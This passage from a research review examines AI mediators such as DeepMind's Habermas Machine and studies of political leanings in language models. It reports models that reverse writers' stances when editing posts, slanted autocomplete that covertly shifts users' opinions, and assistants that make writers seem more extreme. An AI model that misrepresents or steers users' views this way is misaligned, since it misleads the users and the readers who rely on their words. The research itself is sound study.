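To compare the machine with people, Tessler and colleagues recruited 75 groups of six and picked one person in each group at random to be the mediator. They trained the mediators to write group statements and offered them a generous bonus for each one the group preferred. In every round, the other members saw one statement from their human mediator and one from the machine. They preferred the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time and the human's 44 per cent. They also endorsed the machine's statements more strongly and rated them higher in quality.

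Some of this advantage came from length. The machine's statements averaged 126 words and the humans' averaged 105, and participants tended to favour longer statements. But participants still endorsed the machine's statements more after the researchers adjusted for length.

The team also asked 155 outsiders to rate the statements. The outsiders found the machine's statements clearer, more informative, more logical and better at capturing the majority's view, and were less likely to think they represented the writer's personal opinion. In the article's summary, the team writes that the machine's statements were rated higher for "perceived fairness", but the outsiders' ratings of the two kinds of statement did not differ statistically on whether they summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority view.

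The human mediators were not professionals but came from the same pool as the other participants. *habermas machine* calls them untrained, though they received instructions and practice. A facilitator at a real assembly is experienced and can ask a member what she meant. *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026) describes a later experiment on disputes between a buyer and a seller, which also used crowdworkers as its human mediators. Comparing an AI mediator with experienced professionals would be far more informative about what an assembly gains or loses by replacing its facilitators.

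The comparison with human mediators also covered only first drafts, because their groups had no critique round. In the machine's main experiments, group members preferred the revised statement to the first one 64 to 68 per cent of the time. They may have preferred it because they had put effort into it, so the team ran another experiment with 245 people in which everyone wrote critiques but the machine used them for only some of the revised statements. Participants ranked the statements that used their critiques higher. So critiques do help, but it is unknown how well the human mediators would have done with them.

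The participants knew that an algorithm had written the group statements. Cohen and Kugelberg (2025) argue in a letter to *Science*, *AI Mediators May Change Deliberative Outcomes*, that this may have influenced how people judged them. Someone who believes a machine is objective may trust its statement more, and may believe this because they misunderstand the machine's design choices, such as how it ranks candidate statements. A researcher could test for this effect by showing people identical statements and telling half the people that a human wrote them. If the machine's advantage depends partly on the label, assembly members may be less critical of an AI's draft than of one from the organisers.

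### Endorsement as a measure of success

DeepMind trained the Habermas Machine to write statements that people would endorse, then judged it largely by whether they did. This isn't circular, because the team tested it on new people and included topics it had kept out of the training. But endorsement alone doesn't show that a statement represents people well, since they may also endorse it because it is well written or too vague to object to.

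Bakker and colleagues tested whether the earlier system's statements depended on the people in the group by sometimes leaving out the opinions of one or two of the five members without telling anyone. The excluded members agreed with the resulting statement less than the included members did, by 0.47 points on a seven-point scale, so the statements were not just generic text that anyone would like.

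Half a point is a small difference, though, for people whose opinions were left out completely. The excluded members also rated the quality of the writing about as highly as everyone else did. In an assembly, a member whose view was missing from the draft might like it slightly less but see nothing obviously wrong, and vote to approve it.

A critique in Communications of the ACM objects that the study focused on agreement and endorsement and left out social and relational factors such as mutual respect. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reviews similar criticisms, including the more fundamental one that deliberation shouldn't aim at consensus at all. Even if consensus is a good goal, endorsement shouldn't be the only measure, because an AI mediator could score very well on it while steering every group it serves, provided the groups like the results.

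### Why the groups converged

The second main result concerns people's views before and after deliberation. The researchers measured each group's agreement on a position such as "taxes are too high" as the gap between the percentage who agreed and the percentage who disagreed. A group split four to one scores 60 (80 minus 20), and a unanimous group scores 100.

Group agreement rose by about eight points on average across the three main sets of groups. In one set, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent. In a group of five, one person switching from the smaller side to the larger adds 40 points, so an average rise of eight equals one person switching in every five discussions. That is a substantial effect for 15 minutes of typing, but participants reported no change in their view in 60 per cent of rounds. They said they had moved closer to the group in 30 per cent.

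Participants were more willing to adopt the machine's words. In two-thirds of rounds, they said the final group statement expressed their current view better than their own original paragraph did. Some had probably changed their minds, and others may have thought the machine worded their view better than they had, but nobody could tell the two groups apart in a real assembly.

To find out whether reading other people's opinions was enough to cause the convergence, Tessler and colleagues had 372 people read and rate one another's paragraphs without a mediator. Group agreement did not change, which suggests that mediation did something that exposure to other views did not. But the comparison groups also had no critique round and no proposed statement to react to, so it is unclear which part of the process mattered.

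In the experiment with human mediators, an exploratory analysis found similar convergence in the rounds where the human's statement won. *habermas machine* reports that the two kinds of mediator did about equally well at raising agreement. The researchers accept that the mediation process may be responsible, rather than anything specific to the AI. But participants in those rounds had also read the machine's statement, so the experiment can't fully separate the two influences.

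If the process is what moves people, the machine has no special power to persuade, which is reassuring. But it also means people tend to move towards a reasonable-sounding statement of common ground whoever writes it, and a single model could have that influence in every group. Tessler and colleagues found no statistical link between political slant in the machine's statements and the direction in which people moved, but the influence itself is their main result.

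The team repeated the procedure with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population. The Sortition Foundation, which specialises in selecting members for citizens' assemblies, recruited them for three one-hour online sessions. Endorsement was similarly high and group agreement rose again, so the findings do not depend on using people who take online surveys for money. The team calls this a virtual citizens' assembly, but its members heard no experts and never spoke to one another. The results are therefore little evidence of how the machine would perform among people who had spent several weekends learning about a subject and arguing over it.

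### How much weight the minority got

A mediator can raise agreement by siding with the majority every time. To see whether the machine did this, the researchers used software that turns a piece of text into a long list of numbers representing its meaning. For each question they drew a line between the numbers for "yes" and the numbers for "no", and located every opinion and group statement along it. They then estimated the weight *w* that best fitted this equation:

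statement's position = *w* × minority's position + (1 − *w*) × majority's position

In divided groups, the minority made up 29 per cent of members on average. Its weight was 0.29 in the first statements, exactly proportional to its size, and 0.36 in the revised ones. According to the researchers, the first statement appealed to the majority, the minority complained in its critiques, and the machine then moved the text towards the minority's view. This fits the finding that critiques improve the statements, and it is evidence against the suspicion that the machine simply favours the larger group.

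The measurement is fairly rough. A person's position on the line accounted for only about 41 per cent of the variation in how people rated their own stance. An average weight of 0.29 could come from a machine that treats every minority proportionally or from one that overweights some minorities and ignores others. The line measures which side a text leans to, but not whether the text includes the minority's actual reasons. The outside raters, who read the statements, saw no difference between the machine's statements and the human mediators' in whether the minority view was included.

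Although the revised statements gave the minority extra weight, people's opinions were still more likely to move towards the majority. The larger side gained support in 29 to 32 per cent of rounds and the smaller side in 20 to 26 per cent. The researchers found no sign that reading more majority-leaning statements caused this.

A minority view that gets weight in a group's statement may still not influence an AI. Suppose a statement on assisted dying says that the assistant should refuse, and adds that some members had serious concerns about abandoning people in distress. The minority's concerns get a respectable share of the text, but a developer writing a value document needs a rule to train on, and the rule in this statement is to refuse.

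### Newer models and newer designs

DeepMind built the Habermas Machine on Chinchilla, its 2022 language model, which is very old for this field. The generative model has 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and the reward model has 1.4 billion. A current model would almost certainly write better prose and could read many more opinions at once. It is less clear whether it would mediate better. According to Tessler and colleagues, the simulated election did more than the drafting to produce statements people strongly endorsed.

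The 2024 study compared the small specialised model with a newer one, Gemini 1.5 Pro, and reported that the specialised model performed better. *habermas machine* explains that the test measured how well the models predicted people's rankings of statements. Gemini did not write any statements, so the comparison does not show whether it would have drafted a better compromise. Gemini had also received no special training for the task.

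It is also unclear whether the method would work for large groups. The experiments used groups of up to five, and Tessler and colleagues warn that seeking endorsement from a very large group might produce short, bland statements. They suggest working in layers, though nobody has yet shown that this works. A thousand residents would sit at 100 virtual tables of ten, and the machine would find common ground at each table, then among ten tables at a time, and finally among the ten clusters. One advantage is that residents could inspect the statements at every layer. But a view held by two people at every table might appear in each table's statement only as a brief reservation, which the machine would then summarise again at the later layers.

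On *Habermolt*, the platform where AI representatives deliberate for their users, each representative may itself propose a candidate statement when it finds an important position missing, and all of them rank the candidates. In the assisted dying example, a representative could have proposed B. However, the representatives that the platform hosts run on the same model, so a blind spot in that model could still affect most of the candidates.

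Low, Duys and colleagues, who built the platform, also compared ten ways of writing a consensus statement, using data from ten deliberations. They found a trade-off between statements that participants' representatives would recognise as their own and statements specific enough for a policymaker to use. Their deployed system did best on recognition, and a single model told to be specific did best on specificity. The trade-off seems plausible, since naming a deadline or a responsible body gives people something to disagree with.

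The evidence for it is shaky, though, because the judges were language models and they disagreed badly. One rated the specific statements as representing participants better than those from a plain one-step summary in only 26 per cent of comparisons, and the other did so in 87 per cent. Choosing a mediator for a real assembly from such scores, without asking the people involved, would be unwise.

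Other designs give the model less to write. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* distinguishes AI that discovers agreement among positions people have written from AI that generates the consensus itself, and argues for the first. A project with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders, described in *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025), falls between the two. A language model extracted the separate ideas from participants' own "bridging" statements and reworded them, with instructions to keep the original words and phrases. Local language experts checked the result against the originals, and the wording became final only when a group with members from all sides considered it fair. This takes much longer than the few seconds the Habermas Machine needs, but it lets people who know what the participants said compare that with what the model wrote.

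No independent team seems to have published a direct replication of the Habermas Machine results. The closest study is an experiment at the University of Turku in Finland, which Jäske, Kulha and colleagues describe in a conference abstract, *How AI Affects Deliberative Processes and Their Outcomes?* In spring 2026, about 400 students deliberated on the use of AI in higher education. The researchers separately varied whether AI helped participants learn about the issue and whether it helped combine their viewpoints, which gives four versions of the process. They planned to compare changes in knowledge, attitudes and trust, along with participants' ratings of the outcome, but the abstract does not report results. If one of the four versions used no AI, the experiment will have a human-only arm, which the DeepMind study lacked.

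## Do a model's political leanings reach the group's conclusions?

Language models favour one side of many contested questions, and when they edit people's writing they tend to shift it in consistent directions. Nobody seems to have shown that such a leaning changes what a deliberating group concludes. The most direct test is the Habermas Machine study, which found no effect but was too imprecise to rule out an effect large enough to change the result of a close vote.

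### Groups that moved the same way

Every group in the study's virtual citizens' assembly discussed the same nine questions, so Tessler and colleagues could check whether groups with different members moved towards the same answers. On five of the questions, they did:

| Position | Agreed before | Agreed after | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try to reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% | below 0.001 |
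| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK | 39% | 51% | below 0.001 |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% | below 0.05 |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% | below 0.05 |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% | below 0.05 |

The p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a shift at least as large as the one observed. Opinion on Brexit did not change. Opposition to free childcare from birth rose from 33 to 41 per cent, but a rise of that size could easily be due to chance.

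The team called this analysis exploratory, and the three weaker results call for some caution. With nine questions and a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm on each, the chance of at least one is about 37 per cent. The prison and asylum shifts are much harder to dismiss. The asylum shift also turned a minority into a narrow majority, so an assembly voting after the mediation would have made the opposite recommendation to one voting before it.

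Habermas would expect free discussion to produce shifts like these. Perhaps someone in most groups pointed out what prisons cost or how many prisoners reoffend. But the groups also had the same mediator, and any political leaning in it would have pushed them all in the same direction. They also shared the wording of the questions, which Chinchilla, the model underlying the mediator, had drafted from examples that the researchers wrote, although people vetted the results.

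The direction of the shifts doesn't show whether the mediator's political leanings influenced the groups. A left-leaning mediator would explain the movement on prisons, asylum, wages and net zero, but not on national pride. On all five questions, people moved towards agreeing with the position as worded. A mediator could produce this pattern through a slant that is neither left nor right, such as writing warmly about whatever subject it receives. Participants could also have become more agreeable after an hour of looking for common ground. Five questions are far too few to choose between these explanations.

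The assembly had no comparison groups in which human mediators led discussions of the same nine questions. If the views of such groups had shifted in the same directions as those of the AI-mediated ones, the AI's leaning would be an unlikely cause of the shift.

### What the bias test could detect

The team instead looked for a sign of the leaning inside the assembly. As in their analysis of minority views, they used software to place each opinion and group statement on a line between "no" and "yes". Each group's bias score on a question was the share of the machine's statements that fell on the "yes" side of the group's median opinion. If slanted statements were moving people, more people should have moved towards "yes" in the groups with higher scores.

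The estimated slope was 0.11, with a standard error of 0.07 and a p-value of 0.152. Tessler and colleagues concluded in the article's summary that the shifts "were not attributable to biases in the AI". That is stronger than the result allows, as the 95 per cent confidence interval shows:

0.11 ± 1.98 × 0.07 ≈ −0.03 to 0.25

The data are compatible with no effect or with an effect more than twice as large as the estimate. Suppose that 70 per cent of the mediator's statements fell on the "agree" side, compared with 50 per cent for an even-handed mediator. If the slope relates one proportion to another, as the article's description suggests, a slope of 0.11 would move about two people in every 100 towards agreement, and a slope of 0.25 would move five.

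Both figures are far smaller than the 12-point shift on asylum, so a slant of this kind and size probably didn't cause most of it. But without those two points, support for easier asylum would have ended at 49 per cent instead of 51. A test used to approve a mediator for a real assembly would have to be precise enough to rule out a two-point effect.

The test also relies on some groups getting more slanted statements than others. If the machine's statements had been equally slanted towards "agree" in every group, all the scores would be the same, and there would be no differences between groups to test. A slant that appeared on some questions but not others, such as on prisons but not on Brexit, might still be detectable. However, the team generally used statistical models that can give each question its own baseline, which would absorb any slant that all groups shared on that question. The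 average bias score would be more informative here than the slope, because an average far above one half would suggest a slant common to all groups, but the article's text reports only the slope.

This is a serious gap, because a leaning that comes from training is exactly the kind of slant that every group would share.

The bias score could also miss a slant in framing. The software separates each text's position on the yes–no line from the rest of its content, and the score uses only the position. Suppose two statements both recommend reviewing prison sentences, but one opens with the cost of prisons and the other with the victims of crime. They could have the same position on the line and still move readers in opposite directions.

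Across the study's main experiments, 96 per cent of the group statements fell within the range of the members' own opinions on that line, so the machine rarely took a position more extreme than any member's. But in a group that ranged from strongly for to strongly against, a statement could lean far to either side and still fall within that range.

### The dispute over questionnaires

The bias test measured the machine's statements, not the model's own opinions. Researchers usually measure a model's opinions by giving it a questionnaire designed for people. The most popular is the Political Compass Test, which uses responses to 62 agree-or-disagree statements to place the respondent on an economic axis (left to right) and a social axis (libertarian to authoritarian).

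*Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) gave the test to eight models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families in 14 languages, varying details such as the instructions, the answer format and the order of the options. Most of the models scored as libertarian-left on average, but the language, the answer format and the phrasing of the instructions all significantly affected their scores. It also found that the test's scoring puts degenerate answers in the centre, so a model that isn't really responding to the content of the statements can look moderate.

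Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, doubt that the test measures political views. They found that further training changed models' scores, and that politically neutral text had the same effect as political text. They argue that people, by contrast, don't change their politics after reading mathematical formulae.

This is a good reason not to describe the score as the model's belief. But an assembly organiser needs to know how the model behaves under the particular instructions it is given. If small changes in wording can shift its political leaning, the organiser's own wording might introduce a leaning by accident.

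Questionnaires do have a practical advantage. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025), which analyses millions of responses, argues that fixed answers are consistent and that collecting free text on this scale would take too much computation. But the paper accepts that its results show only a model's positions on this one test, not how it reasons about politics when its answers aren't restricted. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) uses thousands of real motions from the Dutch, Norwegian and Spanish parliaments instead of questionnaire statements. Because it includes every motion from a given period, the researchers can't skew the result by choosing the questions, and no single phrasing matters much. This is a clear improvement, but it still tests how a model votes, while an AI mediator's job is to write.

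Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *IssueBench*, came closer to that job. They collected thousands of writing requests from real conversations with chatbots and replaced the subject of each one with 212 political issues in turn, producing requests such as one for a blog post about AI regulation. They gave these requests to eight models from late 2024. One of the eight, Llama 3.1 70B, then rated all the responses, including its own, on a five-point scale from entirely positive to entirely negative. The researchers counted a model as having a default stance on an issue if at least half of its responses on that issue got the same rating.

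Every model had a default stance on at least 70 per cent of the issues, though a model that is reliably neutral on an issue also counts as having one. GPT-4o-mini, for example, had a default stance on 180 of the 212 issues. It was neutral on 69 of these and consistently positive or negative on the other 111. Taking a side is uncontroversial on some issues, since about 25 of the 212 concern crimes or hateful ideologies, such as domestic violence and fascism. Even if all 25 are among the 111, GPT-4o-mini still took a side on about 86 others without being told to.

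The eight models also had very similar political leanings. On a subset of 20 issues, all of them were much closer to the opinions of Democratic voters in the US than to those of Republican voters.

### Leanings in edited text

A model that takes sides in its own essays might still preserve people's views when it rewrites their words. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) tested this with nine models from the Llama, GPT, Gemma, Ministral and Qwen families. The models either improved people's social media posts or turned people's arguments into posts. The 13 topics included political questions and moral ones, such as abortion, cloning and the death penalty. The researchers told every model to keep the user's voice and meaning.

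They scored each text before and after editing on a scale from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour), using a set of five automatic classifiers. The bias on a post is the difference:

β = score after editing − score before editing

If a model made only random mistakes, β would average about zero, but for almost every combination of model and topic it did not. In one example, a woman joked in a post that wanting a better world must make her ugly. Llama 3.1 8B rewrote the post as a proud declaration of support for equality, and the score rose from 0.70 to 0.97.

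That writer would probably accept the edit, since it still supports feminism. In other cases, a model reversed the writer's position. Ministral 3 8B turned a sarcastic post about the "climate change hoax" into a sincere warning about melting ice. Tsirtsis and colleagues left such reversals out of their main analysis because users would be unlikely to publish them, but counted how often they happened. The table shows the percentages for Gemma 3 12B, a small open model, and GPT-5.6 Luna, the only proprietary model of the nine.

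| Topic | Gemma: for to against | Gemma: against to for | GPT-5.6 Luna: for to against | GPT-5.6 Luna: against to for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminism | 0.4 | 60.8 | 0.9 | 18.8 |
| Gun control | 0.2 | 31.6 | 0.6 | 20.8 |
| Death penalty | 21.8 | 0.3 | 11.2 | 1.6 |
| Atheism | 19.3 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 3.6 |
| Donald Trump | 7.9 | 7.7 | 2.7 | 3.6 |

GPT-5.6 Luna reversed the position of far fewer posts than Gemma did on most of these topics, so better models may preserve writers' views more reliably when editing. But Luna still turned about a fifth of the arguments against gun control into posts in favour of it.

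Some of these reversals may be errors by the classifiers, which agreed with human labels on only about 82 per cent of the original posts about feminism. The classifiers could also misclassify cheerful posts as supportive. When Gemma 3 12B improved posts, its average bias was towards "in favour" on every topic except atheism, including both Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, which ordinary partisanship can't explain. Part of the effect may be that models make posts more upbeat when asked to polish them, which turns complaints about a subject into something closer to praise.

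To find out whether the models' own opinions played a part, Tsirtsis and colleagues had them complete sentences such as "Regarding abortion, I believe that" for each topic. These opinions correlated with the editing biases at *r* = 0.41, so they account for about 17 per cent of the variation in bias. That is a moderate link at best, and the effective sample is small, because five models that behave very similarly on six topics provide little more information than six data points would.

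Atheism was the exception. The models expressed a positive opinion of it when asked directly, but their edits tended to push posts against it. For example, Gemma 3 12B rewrote a post denying that Jesus was real as a tribute to his continuing influence. Again, this looks to me more like a habit of making posts uplifting than a religious view. Either way, an organiser who had only asked the models for their opinions would have predicted the wrong direction.

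The best evidence that a model's political leaning can slant its editing comes from a smaller experiment in the paper's appendix. The researchers added one of a range of seven political viewpoints to Gemma's instructions and left the rest of the task unchanged. The editing biases moved in the expected directions. For example, as the viewpoint became more conservative, the bias in favour of abortion shrank and eventually reversed. This also suggests that the classifiers were measuring more than positive tone.

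An operator can create a leaning in this way without meaning to. The social network X has a feature that uses the model Grok to explain users' posts. Tsirtsis and colleagues recreated it and tested it on 78 posts about abortion, half pro-life and half pro-choice. Grok's explanations supported the pro-life posts much more often. The researchers traced the difference to a guideline in X's published instructions to give insights that challenge "mainstream narratives" if necessary. When they removed that guideline, they found no statistically significant bias. The posts dated from 2016 and another model judged the explanations, so the exact figures need checking. But testing a model before an assembly will not be enough if the organisers then give it different instructions.

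The similarity between models matters more for independence than the size of any one bias. IssueBench and the editing experiment both suggest that models from different companies might share many errors, so an assembly reviewing the values of one company's AI might gain little independence by using a competitor's model as its mediator. Tsirtsis and colleagues tentatively attribute the similarity to overlapping training data from the internet. They also cite a finding by Buyl and others that models tend to reflect the ideology of the region where their developers work, so a mediator from a different part of the world might be a better choice. In the editing experiment, though, even the Chinese Qwen models had largely the same biases as the American ones.

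### From a slanted text to a group's verdict

Researchers have measured political leanings in models and slant in the posts that models edit, but it is an inference that the slant would carry over to group statements. A model editing a post starts with one person's text, whereas the Habermas Machine's drafts go through elections and a round of critiques. A statement that obviously favoured one side would probably lose votes from the other, so these steps might remove much of the slant, though not a slight one that every draft shares.

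There is better evidence that group statements influence opinions. Tessler and colleagues found that the more strongly participants endorsed the final statement, the more their later views reflected what others in the group had thought at the start. This is a correlation, and people who were already changing their minds may have liked the statement more for that reason. Tessler and colleagues attribute the movement towards majority views to the contents of the statements. If they are right, a slant in the contents could presumably move people too, but the bias test left this unresolved.

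AI can also change a group's decision without writing its conclusions. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), groups with an AI facilitator divided money between charities differently from groups without one. The difference need not have come from any leaning in the model, because a facilitator that merely gets people to talk longer about an unfamiliar charity might have the same effect.

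No published experiment seems to have changed only the mediator's leaning and compared the groups' verdicts, which is what *D* requires. Until someone runs that experiment, we can say only that a leaning could plausibly reach a group's conclusions, and that the effect on any one group would probably be small. Tsirtsis and colleagues use a mathematical model to argue that small shifts can grow as they spread through a social network.

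The studies also provide little evidence about questions of AI values, because none of the nine assembly questions or the 13 editing topics concerned how an AI should behave. A model's opinion on prisons is mostly an unintended result of its training data, whereas developers deliberately train models to follow rules about, for example, assisted dying, so leanings on those rules may be stronger. Röttger and colleagues found that instructions could make models take any side on most issues, but that stronger default stances were harder to overcome. If that is also true of trained rules, telling an AI mediator to be neutral would work least well when an assembly is judging the rules that the mediator's developer cared about most.

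## What changes when AI rewrites participants' own words?

A mediator works from the opinions members submit, which a language model may already have changed. Writing assistants finish people's sentences, turn notes into paragraphs and polish drafts, and an assembly could reasonably offer one to members who find writing hard. But the assistant may change what a member thinks, or it may misreport her opinion to everyone else without changing it. An organiser who sees only the finished text can't tell which has happened.

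Suppose her opinion sits on a scale from 0 to 100, where 100 means that an AI assistant should always refuse to discuss assisted dying. Let *b* be her opinion before she writes, *a* her opinion afterwards, and *t* the opinion that readers would attribute to her from the text:

*t* − *b* = (*a* − *b*) + (*t* − *a*)

In a hypothetical example, a participant rates her opinion at 55 before writing with AI and at 60 afterward, but readers of her text place it at 70. Her opinion has moved by five points, and the text overstates her final opinion by ten. Both differences can also arise without AI, so a researcher still needs a comparison group that writes without it.

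### When the writer's opinion moves

Early evidence came from autocomplete. In *Interacting with next-phrase suggestions* (2022), people wrote film reviews with a system that suggested slanted phrases, and those who already shared the slant did not notice it until the researchers told them.

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 1,506 people in the United States each wrote a short post on whether social media is good for society. One group wrote alone, while the others had a GPT-3 assistant that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. Some of them got an assistant that the researchers had secretly instructed to argue that social media is good, and the rest got one instructed to argue that it is bad.

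People who wrote with a slanted assistant were about twice as likely to argue its side in their sentences as people who wrote alone. In a later survey, 45 per cent of those whose assistant favoured social media said social media was good for society, compared with 35 per cent of those who wrote alone. The shifts in opinion were small by the usual conventions, at 0.22 standard deviations with that assistant and 0.19 with the one critical of social media. People who rushed followed the assistant more closely, but it also influenced the posts of people who took four to six minutes. Even among people whose own view the assistant contradicted, only 30 per cent noticed that its suggestions were unbalanced.

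Jakesch and colleagues didn't ask for opinions before the task, because stating a view might have committed people to it. A follow-up led by Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University, with several of the same researchers, did ask for them. Dolan (2026) describes its two experiments in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*.

In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in education. Some wrote alone, some received suggestions from GPT-3.5 that favoured testing, and others read a list of the model's arguments before writing without the assistant. People who used the assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position, on a five-point scale, than people who wrote alone. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, the scale ran from 1 for "no" to 5 for "yes", with 3 for "not sure",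 so half a point is a quarter of the way from "not sure" to "yes".

The list of arguments had a weaker effect than the assistant. If the arguments alone had explained the shift, it would be hard to call it steering. The extra effect seems to come from writing with the model. But people may instead have skimmed the list, whereas autocomplete showed them each argument as they typed.

About 30 per cent of the assistant's users accepted none of its suggested words, yet their opinions also shifted. This is more striking because they were probably less sympathetic to its position to begin with.

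In the second experiment, 1,097 people gave their opinions weeks before writing about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. This time the assistant used GPT-4. The opinions of people who wrote with the assistant moved towards its position, while the opinions of people who wrote alone did not shift.

The researchers also warned some participants beforehand that the assistant was biased, and told others right after they wrote. Neither message reduced the shift, and the senior author, Mor Naaman, says "Nothing helped" in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*. With 1,097 people split across four topics and several conditions, the experiment could have missed a small benefit, but organisers shouldn't rely on such warnings.

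Nobody knows how long the change lasts, because the experiments measured only short-term effects. In an assembly that votes the same afternoon, a short-lived shift would be enough to affect the result.

### Agreeing only with what the assistant offers

People don't simply accept whatever an AI assistant suggests, so it isn't obvious how the assistant changes their views. Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, interviewed 19 people who had just written about social media with a slanted assistant, and replayed each session to help them recall their thinking. Participants described reading a suggestion, asking themselves whether they agreed, and then adapting it with their own wording and examples. They felt in control because they could reject or edit any suggestion, but they chose only among ideas the assistant had offered.

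One participant had planned to write mainly about the benefits of social media, but accepted suggestions about fake news and harassment because they "weren't wrong". Others disagreed with a suggestion and argued against it, so they still wrote about a subject the assistant had introduced.

Bhat and colleagues analysed 1,291 of the writing sessions from the 2023 experiment. The critical assistant often raised addiction, bullying and loneliness, and its users devoted more of their posts to those subjects than people who wrote alone did. Participants who saw at least one suggestion on a topic had about four times the odds of writing about it. When only the text they typed themselves was counted, the odds were 1.65 times as high.

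Bhat and colleagues do not present these figures as strictly causal. An autocomplete assistant continues what a person has already typed, so someone who starts with bullying gets more suggestions about bullying. The differences between groups are better evidence of causation, because the 2023 experiment randomly assigned people to the assistants.

In a deliberation on assisted dying, a cautious assistant might keep suggesting sentences about vulnerable patients and the need for safeguards, but never one about a patient who wants a frank answer. A member could accept only the sentences she believes and still submit a one-sided contribution. The effect of an ordinary assistant would probably be smaller than in these experiments, whose designers deliberately slanted the suggestions. In the 2023 experiment, 86 per cent of the full sentences the model suggested supported the intended side.

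### When the text misreports the writer

A member who has already made up her mind may ask a model only to put her opinion into better words. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, studied what readers then conclude about her. Across three studies with writers, 2,939 people in the UK wrote about political propositions with and without AI, and 11,091 readers judged the results of two of them. (Röttger also led the IssueBench study of models' own stances.)

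In the main study, 1,501 writers each rated their agreement with three propositions, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words on each one. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote another paragraph based on the writer's rating, reasons or paragraph. Finally, the researchers asked the writers to edit the AI's text until it reflected their opinions.

Writers edited the AI's text in only 23 per cent of cases, and most of their edits were minor. They strictly preferred the AI's text to their own in 63 per cent of cases. They had already finished their own paragraphs, so they weren't choosing it to save effort. When Röttger and colleagues asked why, slightly more than half of those who preferred the AI's version said it reflected their opinion better.

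The readers did not know who or what had written each paragraph. The main comparison left out cases where the writer had preferred her own text, because she would be unlikely to send the AI's version. On scales of 0 to 100, readers saw the following changes, some of which the writers had said they would dislike:

| Readers' impression | Average change with AI | How acceptable writers found such a change (0 to 100) |
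|---|---|---|
| The text is more informative | +23.4 | 72.5 |
| The text is clearer | +9.5 | 80.8 |
| The text is more relevant | +8.7 | 71.7 |
| The writer's political opinion is more extreme | +4.5 | 35.0 |

Writers also seemed more optimistic, less angry and 7.8 points more confident. The odds that readers would place a writer in a higher category of education were 5.3 times as high. Readers could therefore think a mini-public is more educated than it is.

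The effect on extremity differs from the shift towards one side of a topic that Tsirtsis and colleagues measured in edited posts, because it can make supporters seem more strongly in favour and opponents more strongly against. The average opinion might barely move, but a mediator reading the contributions would see less room for compromise than the members would.

The assistants also made writers seem more alike on 22 of the 29 attributes that readers judged. They raised apparent confidence by 18.3 points for writers who had seemed unsure, but by only 2.6 points for those who already seemed confident. An assembly needs to know who is unsure, since those members may benefit most from another hour of discussion.

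Röttger and colleagues compared readers' impressions with writers' own answers to the same questions, and found that AI assistance made the impressions less accurate. The comparison tests the objection that the AI's version might be more accurate than the writer's. Many people hold firm opinions but write about them weakly, so a more confident paragraph could correct a false impression.

The distortion was smaller when the model had more of the writer's own text. It averaged 10.5 points across 20 attributes when the model received only a rating, and 4.8 when it received the whole paragraph and was told to rewrite it. All three models changed impressions in much the same ways, so switching to another company's assistant would have made little difference.

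### Three attempts to fix the text

Röttger and colleagues tested whether writers accept these changes because they don't know about them. They repeated the procedure with 669 new writers, some of whom had to acknowledge a pop-up disclaimer before editing and again before choosing a version. One disclaimer warned that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme and less open to change. Another described welcome effects such as clearer writing, and a third described both. None of the disclaimers reliably changed how often people edited the AI's text or preferred it to their own.

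In a third study, with 769 writers, researchers tried to reduce the exaggeration in the text itself by telling the models about it and instructing them to preserve the writer's stance. The increase in apparent extremity fell from 7.4 points to 6.2, a difference that was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.08). The instruction may have helped slightly, but most of the distortion remained.

Their other method, reranking, had the model write ten candidate paragraphs and used two further models to choose one. A reward model trained on readers' ratings predicted the stance *s* that readers would see in each candidate. A second model used the writer's list of reasons to predict the stance *s*\* that readers would have seen in her own paragraph. Since 50 is the middle of the scale, the system could calculate how much more extreme a candidate would seem:

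δ = |*s* − 50| − |*s*\* − 50|

The system then chose the candidate with the smallest penalty, *w*|δ|. The weight *w* was 0.688 for a candidate that exaggerated and 0.448 for one that moderated, because more writers had objected to exaggeration than to moderation. Suppose the writer's own paragraph would score 65 and three candidates would score 80, 68 and 60. Their differences from 65, δ, are 15, 3 and −5, and their penalties are about 10.3, 2.1 and 2.2, so the system picks the one that scores 68.

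Reranking cut the increase in apparent extremity from 7.4 points to 3.4. However, the reward models' predictions of stance were off by about six and nine points on average. Reranking can therefore reduce the distortion across many texts, but it doesn't guarantee that any one member's text is faithful.

Writers also liked the reranked text less. They strictly preferred it to their own in 48.8 per cent of cases, compared with 58.9 per cent for the ordinary AI text. Reranking had reduced some of the changes they wanted, cutting the gain in clarity by about a quarter. Readers tend to see confident, clear writers as more extreme, so a system that makes writers seem less extreme also tends to make them seem somewhat less confident and clear. Röttger and colleagues point out that developers therefore have little incentive to sell a less distorting assistant. An assembly organiser doesn't have to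 win customers, so might accept a text that members find a little dull.

### The case for rephrasing

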